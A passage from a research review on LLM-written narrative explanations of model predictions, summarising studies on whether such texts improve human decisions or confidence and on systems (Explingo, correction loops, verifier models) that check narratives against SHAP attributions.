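Another difference matters more for credit and school predictions. The answer to a logic question follows from its text, so if an explanation treats "some" as "all", a reader can find the mistake and work out the right answer. Whether a student passed a course doesn't follow from a table of 12 facts, so a reader can agree with every reason in a narrative and still be unable to tell that this student is an exception. That would explain why text helped with logic and not in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the experts'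 texts were just as easy to check and helped much less.

### Explanations trained on people's decisions

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports a benefit, but from texts that are neither stories nor explanations of a prediction. Participants decided whether a person or an AI had written a short passage. They were given brief bullet points on what to look for, without a recommended answer, so they had no prediction to follow.

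People who read bullet-point explanations from three leading language models were right in 51.3 per cent of 21,263 decisions, barely better than guessing. The models tended to list signs of human authorship no matter who had written the passage. Shu and colleagues then used these decisions to train a program that estimates how likely people are to answer correctly after reading a given explanation. They trained another language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations that scored well on this estimate. In a new experiment, people who read these explanations were right 63.8 per cent of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than with the alternatives, which included explanations trained to match people's preferences.

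The format was the same before and after training, so giving readers cues they could check wasn't enough. The cues also had to lead them to the right answer.

A bank could try the same method on loan narratives by rewarding texts that help staff accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones. It would need many past cases with known outcomes, and loan files may not contain enough information for any text to reveal which predictions are incorrect. Because the training would reward correct decisions rather than faithfulness to the attributions, a narrative that reversed the effect of an applicant's savings would score well if it led readers to the right decision. Someone would still have to check the narratives against the table.

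## Whether the content of the text matters or only its presence

When narratives make people follow an AI more often, the cause could be the reasons in the text, the way it is written or its mere presence. A placebic control, a text that gives no real reasons, can help separate these causes. The idea goes back to a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues tested requests that came with an empty reason. In May 2026, Lukassen and colleagues included such a control in five tests of texts about electricity forecasts. They concluded that the texts didn't improve accuracy on any task, and that their presence raised confidence regardless of their content.

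The only participants in these tests were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The texts were closer to lists than to stories, with at most six bullet points and 200 words. The tests compared a table of data and attributions with the same table plus a text, and none included a template or a chart.

### High ratings with or without attributions

The texts' reputation for quality comes from an earlier experiment that the same group published in January. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had three language models explain forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the attributions (SHAP, LIME or none), the language model and the prompt, which produced 660 texts about three weeks. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored each text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness.

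Texts written from SHAP values averaged 4.28, and texts written without any attributions averaged 4.24. Only relevance to experts differed significantly (3.97 against 3.78). Without attributions, the language model still had the forecast, the inputs and the forecasting model's average error, but it had no information on how the forecasting model had weighed the inputs. Any reasons it gave therefore came from general knowledge about heating or holidays. For lay relevance, the judges considered whether the text helped them understand why the forecasting model made the prediction. Texts without attributions scored 4.31 on this measure, and those with SHAP scored 4.32.

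So these ratings can't distinguish an explanation of the model from a well-written guess. They depended much more on which language model wrote the text. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and a small version of Llama 3 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, so it may have given higher ratings to text in its own style.

### Five tasks

For the May tests, Lukassen and colleagues kept XGBoost, the forecasting model whose explanations had scored best. XGBoost combines many small decision trees. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained 60 weeks of its forecasts. The same two language models then took the role of readers with a limited background in machine learning and made 2,730 judgments.

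In the table below, readers "without text" had the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP values, and usually the model's average error as well. Readers "with text" also had the explanation, except in the learning task, where only the examples came with text. Confidence is on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text | Confidence without text | Confidence with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
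| Error size: choose one of four ranges for the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Placebic control: the same question, with the right text | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Placebic control: with a text about another week | 45.0% | 45.8% | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Changed inputs: does the forecast rise, fall or stay within 5 per cent? | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Learning: estimate the error size after five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
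| Reliability: normal weeks | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Reliability: weeks with abnormal inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The error-size task also had conditions with less information. Readers were right 35.8 per cent of the time with the inputs alone, 38.3 per cent with SHAP values added, 39.2 per cent with the average error added, and 41.7 per cent with both. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test the text without the table, because the text repeats the attributions and the average error, so readers would still have seen them.

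Adding the text to the full table lowered accuracy to 39.2 per cent, but the difference was not significant (odds ratio 0.83, 95 per cent interval 0.47 to 1.48). The drop seems to come from formatting, because answers without a readable confidence rating counted as wrong. These made up 38 of the 240 answers with the text and 13 of the 120 without it. Among the remaining answers, accuracy was 46.5 per cent with the text and 46.7 per cent without.

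The task was also close to impossible with the information available. SHAP values show what pushed a forecast up or down, and a text based on them can hardly show how wrong the forecast will be. The instructions warned readers against defaulting to a "safe" middle answer, but the error was between 5 and 15 per cent in 29 of the 60 weeks, so always choosing that range would have scored 48.3 per cent, more than readers achieved in any condition.

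It is still a fair test of the ratings, because the January instructions defined helpfulness as giving a lay reader enough information to decide how close the forecast is to the true value. The texts based on SHAP scored 4.30 out of 5 for helpfulness, but similar texts didn't help readers make that judgment.

For one week in November 2009, the model forecast that a household would use 175.44 kWh. GPT-4o's explanation ends with advice to "reasonably trust the prediction" within a margin of 25 kWh, but the household used 208.20 kWh, almost 33 kWh more than forecast. The margin comes from the model's typical error over all 60 weeks, so it doesn't reflect how hard a particular week is to predict, and a templated explanation would have had the same problem.

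The results for changed inputs and for learning favour the text, but neither is significant (p = 0.27 and 0.18). SHAP values don't directly give the answer to the question about changed inputs, which was also true of the similar question in the SHAPstories survey. Lukassen and colleagues also calculated the probability that each effect was too small to matter. They had set 95 per cent as the threshold for calling an effect practically zero, and no task came near it. The tests therefore didn't detect a benefit, but they didn't show that there is none.

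### Where confidence rose

In the error-size task, most of the rise in readers' confidence came before they saw the text, although according to the paper's abstract the texts inflate confidence. Average confidence was 3.33 with the inputs alone and 3.81 once readers had the SHAP values and the average error. The text raised it to 3.92, which was not a significant increase (p = 0.62). Lukassen and colleagues also report that confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90, with 0.36 of that 0.44-point rise coming with the table and 0.07 with the text.

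The text didn't significantly raise confidence for changed inputs (p = 0.49), learning (p = 0.97) or reliability (p = 0.82). With changed inputs, confidence even tracked accuracy somewhat better when readers had the text. The claim of inflated confidence therefore depends only on the placebic control, in which the right text raised confidence significantly (p = 0.0015).

### A text about the wrong week

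In the control condition, each reader got a text describing a different week's forecast and attributions. Confidence still rose, from 3.81 to 3.90, but the increase just missed significance (p = 0.051). The right and wrong texts didn't differ significantly in their effect on confidence (p = 0.12), which Lukassen and colleagues take to mean that the presence of a text matters rather than its content.

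Averaged across the two models, confidence was similar with the right and wrong texts, but each model's confidence differed between them, in opposite directions. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right text but only to 3.71 with the wrong one, so content seems to have mattered for that model. GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the right text and rose to 4.09 with the wrong one.

The wrong text also contained information. Under the prompt, each text had to explain how far to trust the forecast, and the figures for this, such as the average error, were the same every week. A text about another week could therefore contain much the same information on the one point the question was about. A placebic text would have left this out, for instance by stating only that the model had analysed the data and produced the most likely value.

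### Abnormal weeks

The reliability task produced the only significant effect on accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues falsified the household's past consumption. For weeks in the cold season, they set the previous week's use about 20 per cent below the lowest value in the data, and for weeks in the warm season, about 20 per cent above the highest. They altered the six weeks before that similarly. Then they ran the forecasting model and SHAP on the false inputs, had new texts written from the results, and asked whether each forecast was reliable.

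Readers recognised 15 per cent of the abnormal weeks as unreliable with the text, compared with 30 per cent without it (p = 0.0003). They also raised fewer false alarms about normal weeks, so the text made them more likely to answer "reliable" for both kinds of week. Similarly, in the human experiments, people with explanations accepted more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. On these figures, the text would raise average accuracy if fewer than about 18 per cent of weeks were abnormal, so an evaluation on ordinary data could easily show a small benefit and miss the harm in abnormal weeks.

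According to Lukassen and colleagues, the texts described the attributions faithfully, so checking them against the table would not have caught the problem. A fixed rule would have caught it, because the previous week's consumption was outside the normal range in every altered case, and a template could print a warning whenever that happens. The researchers recommend placing a separate signal of this kind before the text.

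Almost all of the effect comes from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55 per cent of the abnormal weeks without the text and 29 per cent with it. GPT-4o flagged only 5 per cent without the text, so its rate had little room to fall, and under 1 per cent with it.

### Language models in place of readers

Two LLM judges that differ this much can't both be good stand-ins for a lay reader, and perhaps neither is. Lukassen and colleagues cite a finding by Bona and colleagues that LLM judges reproduce people's broad conclusions about explanations but are less reliable at checking numbers, which most of the five tasks depend on.

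They suspect that the gap between quality and usefulness would be larger with people, who are more easily swayed by fluent writing. That may be right about confidence, but people also have more to gain from the text. Many lay readers can't read a table of SHAP values, and in the SHAPstories survey they were far better at picking the right summary when given a story than when given a plot. A language model can read the table, so a text that repeats it adds almost nothing. The five tasks can't show the benefit to lay readers, because every reader in them had the table and could use it.

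### False reasons for Eurovision results

In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues at the University of Bremen tested how people respond to what they call "bogus explanations", texts that sound plausible but have no connection to the model. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw an AI's guesses, which the researchers had set to be right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also read a ChatGPT explanation of each AI guess. For each explanation, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most.

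When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched to its answer only 8 per cent of the time. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 who had them. The group with explanations reported more trust (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people in total answered the trust questionnaire. All of these differences could be due to chance.

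The false explanations didn't persuade participants to follow the AI, but participants hardly followed it with or without them. The study also had no group with true explanations, so it can't separate the effect of the text's content from the effect of its presence. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although participants had learned that the AI worked only from the artist, country and lyrics. Perhaps the most interesting result is that none of those who commented on the explanations pointed this out, and most found them plausible.

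### The same attributions in three formats

The group later found a much larger effect in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the decisions of 283 people who judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants decided alone, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time, and then decided again. The suggestion came either without an explanation or with one that showed the importance of the student's features through highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

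When the AI disagreed with participants, their odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the chart. Highlighting had no significant effect. The estimates are very uncertain (the interval for text runs from 2 to 22), so they don't show that text persuades more than a chart. The 6.5 figure is for people without experience of AI, and the same analysis implies odds about 1.8 times as high for people with experience.

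The text didn't help the inexperienced group tell good suggestions from bad ones. They switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for experienced readers of the text were 51 and 37 per cent.

Comparing the text or the chart with no explanation is less reliable than comparing them with each other, because the researchers collected the data in two rounds with different AIs. In the first round, which tested highlighting and no explanation, they chose the AI's answers in advance and worked out feature importance to fit them. In the second, which tested the text and the chart, they used a trained model and SHAP values. Some of the difference between the text or chart groups and the no-explanation group could therefore come from the change of AI.

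Many participants barely read the explanations. People spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45 per cent of cases, and they spent about half as long on it when it agreed with them as when it didn't. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of participants did not follow it. The AI agreed with everyone in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it, since it contradicted both the data and the AI.

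Reported trust is a poor guide to such behaviour. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 people who did the same task, apparently including people from the first round of that study. How much they said they trusted the AI was only weakly related to how often they agreed with it. A text that raises a trust score may therefore leave decisions unchanged, as seems to have happened with the Eurovision songs.

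### Empty advice about chess

A chess experiment comes closest to separating the effect of an explanation's content on people from the effect of its presence. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had online workers practise chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group got only the recommendations. Another also got empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

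People found the empty and the useful explanations about equally satisfying, but those who read the useful ones did better on the test. Shymanski and colleagues argue that most explanations, whatever their quality, leave people more satisfied than no explanation, so comparing an explanation only with none reveals little about how good it is. The useful explanations taught exactly the tactics in the test, which an explanation of a credit score usually can't do.

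Other results on empty explanations are mixed. Shymanski, Brue and Sen's *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they raised trust only when people believed the explanation came from a human.

### Content, form and presence

Content most clearly affects what people can do afterwards, as the chess puzzles show, provided it gives them information they need and don't already have. The electricity texts mostly repeated a table that their readers could use, so they unsurprisingly added little. How good a text seems depends far less on whether its content comes from the model, since the ratings hardly changed when the writer had no attributions.

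The form of an explanation can affect whether people change their minds, but there is no sign that it has to be a story. In the student experiment, a bar chart had an effect similar to text. The evidence that the presence of a text alone changes decisions is weak. False texts made no measurable difference with the Eurovision songs, and the result from the electricity forecasts depends on two language models that reacted differently and on a control text that still contained useful information.

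The wrong-week control would be easy to repeat with people. Some loan officers could read the narrative for their applicant, while others read one for a different applicant, edited to remove any facts that would reveal the swap. If both groups followed the model equally often, the reasons in the narrative would have had little effect on whether they followed it.

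## Systems that check a narrative before the user sees it

Software can compare a narrative with the attributions before the user sees it, and have it rewritten if the two disagree. Three systems do this in different ways. The studies of these systems compare narratives from different prompts or language models, or the same narrative before and after correction. They don't include templates or test the texts on users.

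### Explingo's Narrator and Grader

To use the system described in *Explingo*, an organisation first writes about three to five sample narratives in the style it prefers. The Narrator, GPT-4o with a short prompt, imitates these samples when it turns new SHAP values into text. The Grader then scores each text on four measures, each with a maximum of 4:

- **Accuracy:** everything in the text agrees with the SHAP values.
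- **Completeness:** the text gives every feature with its value and direction.
- **Fluency:** the style matches the samples.
- **Conciseness:** the text stays within a set number of words per feature. Longer texts lose marks steadily, down to 0 at twice that length.

GPT-4o assigns the first three scores, and a formula calculates the fourth. The researchers tested the system with nine sets of texts about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malware in PDF files, and students. The table shows average scores for four of the settings they tried. The generated samples in the last row are the Narrator's own texts that received top or nearly top marks from the Grader.

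| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Without samples in the prompt, the texts were accurate but far too long. Adding samples improved the style but made the texts less accurate. The researchers suggest that a more complex prompt makes errors more likely, and that some samples may have contained mistakes.

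But much of the loss may come from the Grader. The paper also lists accuracy by dataset for the two best settings, which both combine one hand-written sample with generated ones. Those nine figures average 3.21, not 3.80, so the 3.80 probably leaves out some datasets, and the generated samples may not have improved accuracy. Nearly 90% of the missing accuracy comes from two sets of texts, the PDF set, which scored 0, and a mushroom set, which scored 1.76.

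The PDF samples included words such as "large", in one case for a 7 KB file. Neither the Narrator nor the Grader had the typical file size, so these words were unsupported but not necessarily false. Adding average values to the prompt should mostly solve this.

The mushroom scores are more worrying because the Grader marked an accurate text as inaccurate. The text correctly reported that, according to the model, broad gills and a lack of odour made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. The researchers speculate that GPT-4o was cautious about a dangerous subject. But in their own sample for that dataset, the same two features make a mushroom look safer, so the Grader may have rejected the text because the attribution was unexpected. A checker with that bias would reject accurate reports of surprising effects.

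The Grader agreed with human accuracy labels on 48 of 50 test texts. But the researchers had adjusted its prompt using the same 50 texts, so it probably does worse on new ones. They suggest hiding low-scoring narratives and showing a chart instead, though they don't report how often that would happen. Writing and grading a narrative cost about 0.4 US cents.

### Two rounds of correction

He and Martens replaced the overall grade with a list of specific errors. Their evaluator uses the extraction method described earlier to compare ranks, signs and values in the text with the SHAP table. The Narrator then receives a list of the features with errors and the type of each error, and revises the text. In the main experiments, the process ends when the evaluator finds no errors or after two revisions.

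He and Martens started with 100 drafts by an older DeepSeek model, each covering four features of a prediction about credit, school results, football, diabetes or strokes. They took the drafts from the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement, and the evaluator flagged 31 of the 100. Five language models then corrected the same drafts, each acting as both writer and evaluator. The table shows how many of the 100 texts the evaluator still flagged after two revisions with each type of feedback.

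| Language model | Feature and type of error | Correct entry as well | Correct entry and advice on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Claude did best. By its own count, the number of flagged texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8 to 100 per cent and rank accuracy from 90.5 to 99 per cent. The three models at the bottom of the table did much better when the feedback included the correct entry. The SHAP table was already in the prompt, but they apparently didn't use it as reliably as Claude and GPT-5 did.

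Claude did worse with the more precise feedback because it was told to move sentences and leave everything else alone, so the vague wording stayed and the evaluator kept misreading it. With the simpler message, Claude rewrote the vague parts. In the ambiguous football story mentioned earlier, it called ball possession the "second most impactful" factor, attempts on goal the third and fouls the fourth. This makes the order clear, but a template would word it the same way, so some of the improvement came from making the narrative less like a story.

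In a longer experiment with up to nine revisions, the five models together still flagged 27 texts, and He and Martens judged 23 of these to be false alarms, mostly caused by ambiguous wording. They didn't look for false texts that passed, and relied instead on the test with shuffled tables by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, which was not very hard. Claude's 3 in 100 therefore counts flagged texts, and the number of wrong texts could be lower or higher.

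When all five models voted on the content of each text, Claude's count fell from 3 to 1, and the cost per narrative tripled from about 2 to about 6 euro cents. Longer narratives are harder to correct. After two revisions, GPT-5's rank accuracy was 97 per cent with four features and 83 per cent with eight.

The last column of the table shows the results when another language model suggested ways to make the text flow better. It recommended grouping the favourable features together, which changed their order of importance, and sometimes reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense. With this advice, every model ended with at least twice as many flagged texts as with the correct entries alone. One suggestion also replaced a draft's guess that a student's perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors" with a definite statement that the model associates zero absences with such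 factors. The evaluator wouldn't flag that change, because rank, sign and value stay the same.

### An added reason passes the check

An invented example shows why. A model estimates a pupil's chance of passing, and a language model writes this draft:

"Two failed classes lowered this pupil's chances the most. Twelve absences lowered them further, because missed lessons leave gaps that are hard to fill. A lack of family support also lowered them slightly."

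| Feature and value | SHAP value | What the evaluator reads in the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed classes: 2 | −0.15 | First, lowers the chance | Correct |
| Absences: 12 | −0.06 | Second, lowers the chance, because missed lessons leave gaps | Correct, but the program ignores the reason |
| Family support: none | +0.03 | Third, lowers the chance | Wrong direction |

All three values and ranks match, but only two of the three signs do, so sign accuracy is 2/3. The Narrator receives feedback that the sign for family support is wrong and rewrites the last sentence: "The lack of support from the family raised the chances slightly, perhaps because the pupil had learned to work independently." All three signs now match, and the program accepts the text.

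The check has corrected a false direction, but the accepted text contains two added reasons where the draft had one. This is more likely when the prompt asks for reasons, especially if the corrected direction is surprising. Either reason could be wrong. For example, most of the pupils with many absences in the training data may have changed schools during the year, and the disruption may have hurt their results more than the missed lessons did. The SHAP table contains no reasons, so it can't be used to check the ones in the text.

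### A second language model as judge

A judge that reads the whole text could flag such reasons. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write an explanation and another, the Verifier, to accept or reject it. The Verifier's instructions include looking for causal mechanisms that the explanation data doesn't support. If it rejects the text, the first model receives its feedback and tries again.

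In the best combination, gpt-oss:20b wrote the texts and qwen3:30b judged them. Both are open models that an organisation can run itself. The researchers also labelled the 940 texts by hand and found 209 of them faulty.

| | Verifier accepted | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 731 sound texts | 713 | 18 |
| 209 faulty texts | 27 | 182 |

Without the Verifier, 22 per cent of the texts reaching users would have been faulty. Among the texts it accepted, under 4 per cent were. The paper reports only 164 blocked texts, apparently because it subtracts the 18 sound texts that the Verifier rejected. The results depend heavily on which model is used as the Verifier. DeepSeek-R1 14B accepted 200 of the same 209 faulty texts, so a second model is not a safeguard until someone has tested it against human labels.

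These results may not carry over to loan decisions. In three of the five tasks, the texts explained which features matter to a model overall, not why it made a particular prediction, so there were fewer chances to reverse the direction of a feature's effect. Mermigkis and colleagues also don't report how often the Verifier caught unsupported causes in particular.

The correction loop ran on 65 faulty texts, with up to ten attempts each. The Verifier eventually accepted 63 or 64 of them, depending on the pair of models. But the Verifier's own feedback guided the corrections, so these numbers don't show that the final texts were right. An explanation typically took five to seven calls to a language model and about three minutes, which is acceptable for a letter about a loan but too slow for a chat.

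### Forbidding added reasons or labelling them

The simplest remedy is a prompt that forbids the language model to add reasons. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a language model to turn attributions for a question-answering system into a single sentence, and tells it not to add facts missing from the evidence. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a language model can fail to follow it. Phi-2's explanation of the $92,000 loan even contradicted directions that the prompt spelled out in words.

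*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The system flags accounts that may be moving stolen money and explains each alert to the bank's analysts. Its prompt forbids speculation and requires the text to name the features behind every warning sign. Evaluators rated explanations of 20 alerts without knowing which model had written each one. The bank's chosen model scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and two others scored 3.65 and 2.55. The most common errors included exaggerated SHAP values, some of them ten times too large. The bank responded with stricter prompts and periodic human review, although a program could easily catch a tenfold error by comparing the values in the text with the original ones.

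The bank's scoring also shows why a complete ban is hard to maintain. Texts scored higher on plausibility when they connected a pattern in the data to a known money-laundering technique, and SHAP values don't supply that connection. Analysts want this kind of interpretation, as did many readers in the earlier experiments.

Labelling keeps the reason and shows the reader where it comes from. The pupil's explanation could read: "General knowledge, not taken from the model: missed lessons can leave gaps." The evaluator in He and Martens already extracts the reasons separately, so adding a label would take very little extra work.

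In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model splits its draft explanation into single claims, tests each against the behaviour of the model it is explaining, and marks it as supported, partially supported, falsified or inconclusive. This could settle whether fewer absences would have raised the pupil's predicted chance of passing, but not whether missed lessons are the reason. The model's behaviour shows only which patterns it learned, not what caused them, so such a reason would still need a label.

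It is uncertain how much labels would help readers. Many participants in the student experiment by Spillner and colleagues barely read the explanations, and readers like them would probably miss a short label showing where a sentence came from.

### Combining a narrative with a template

Showing the attributions beside the text lets a careful reader notice when the text reverses a feature's direction, but not when it gives a false reason. The best evidence is the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, where doctors and medical students handled wrong predictions better when they saw a heatmap as well as text. But lay people did badly with SHAP plots in the SHAPstories survey, so a plot beside the narrative wouldn't help most loan applicants much.

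If the attributions are needed in words, a template can provide them. In a hybrid design, fixed sentences would state each feature's direction and the overall balance, and a language model would add a separate paragraph of context. The model could then not alter the main facts, and one label could cover its whole paragraph. That paragraph would still need checking, because it could contradict the fixed sentences.

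The context could also come from documents instead of a language model's general knowledge. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system that bases its narratives on retrieved documents. The narratives scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgment, compared with 0.56 for plain SHAP output, and covered about 94 per cent of the SHAP weight. Because the comparison is with SHAP output, it doesn't show that such narratives are better than a good template. A document can also support a reason that has nothing to do with the model. For example, a medical guideline would probably describe asthma as dangerous, but the pneumonia model had learned the opposite.

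Pratama and Tseng recommend showing the user the narrative only if it passes their membership, direction and coverage checks, and otherwise showing a fixed template. They don't measure how often the template would be needed, but other studies give a rough idea. The qwen3 Verifier rejected 200 of 940 texts, so about one user in five would get the template if the narratives weren't revised. He and Martens's evaluator still flagged between 3 and 12 texts in 100 after two revisions using the feedback that worked best for each model.

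False alarms do much less harm when there is a fallback, because a user whose narrative is wrongly rejected still gets an accurate explanation. An organisation can therefore use a strict checker. But even a strict checker will miss reasons that the narrative has added unless it checks for them.

With a weak language model, women and younger employees might also receive the template more often than others, since they most often received the less faithful narratives in the audit by Van den Bulck and colleagues. A template is better than a false narrative, but an organisation may not want to send different kinds of letter to different groups. Giving everyone the fixed sentences, with any context in a separate paragraph, would avoid the problem.
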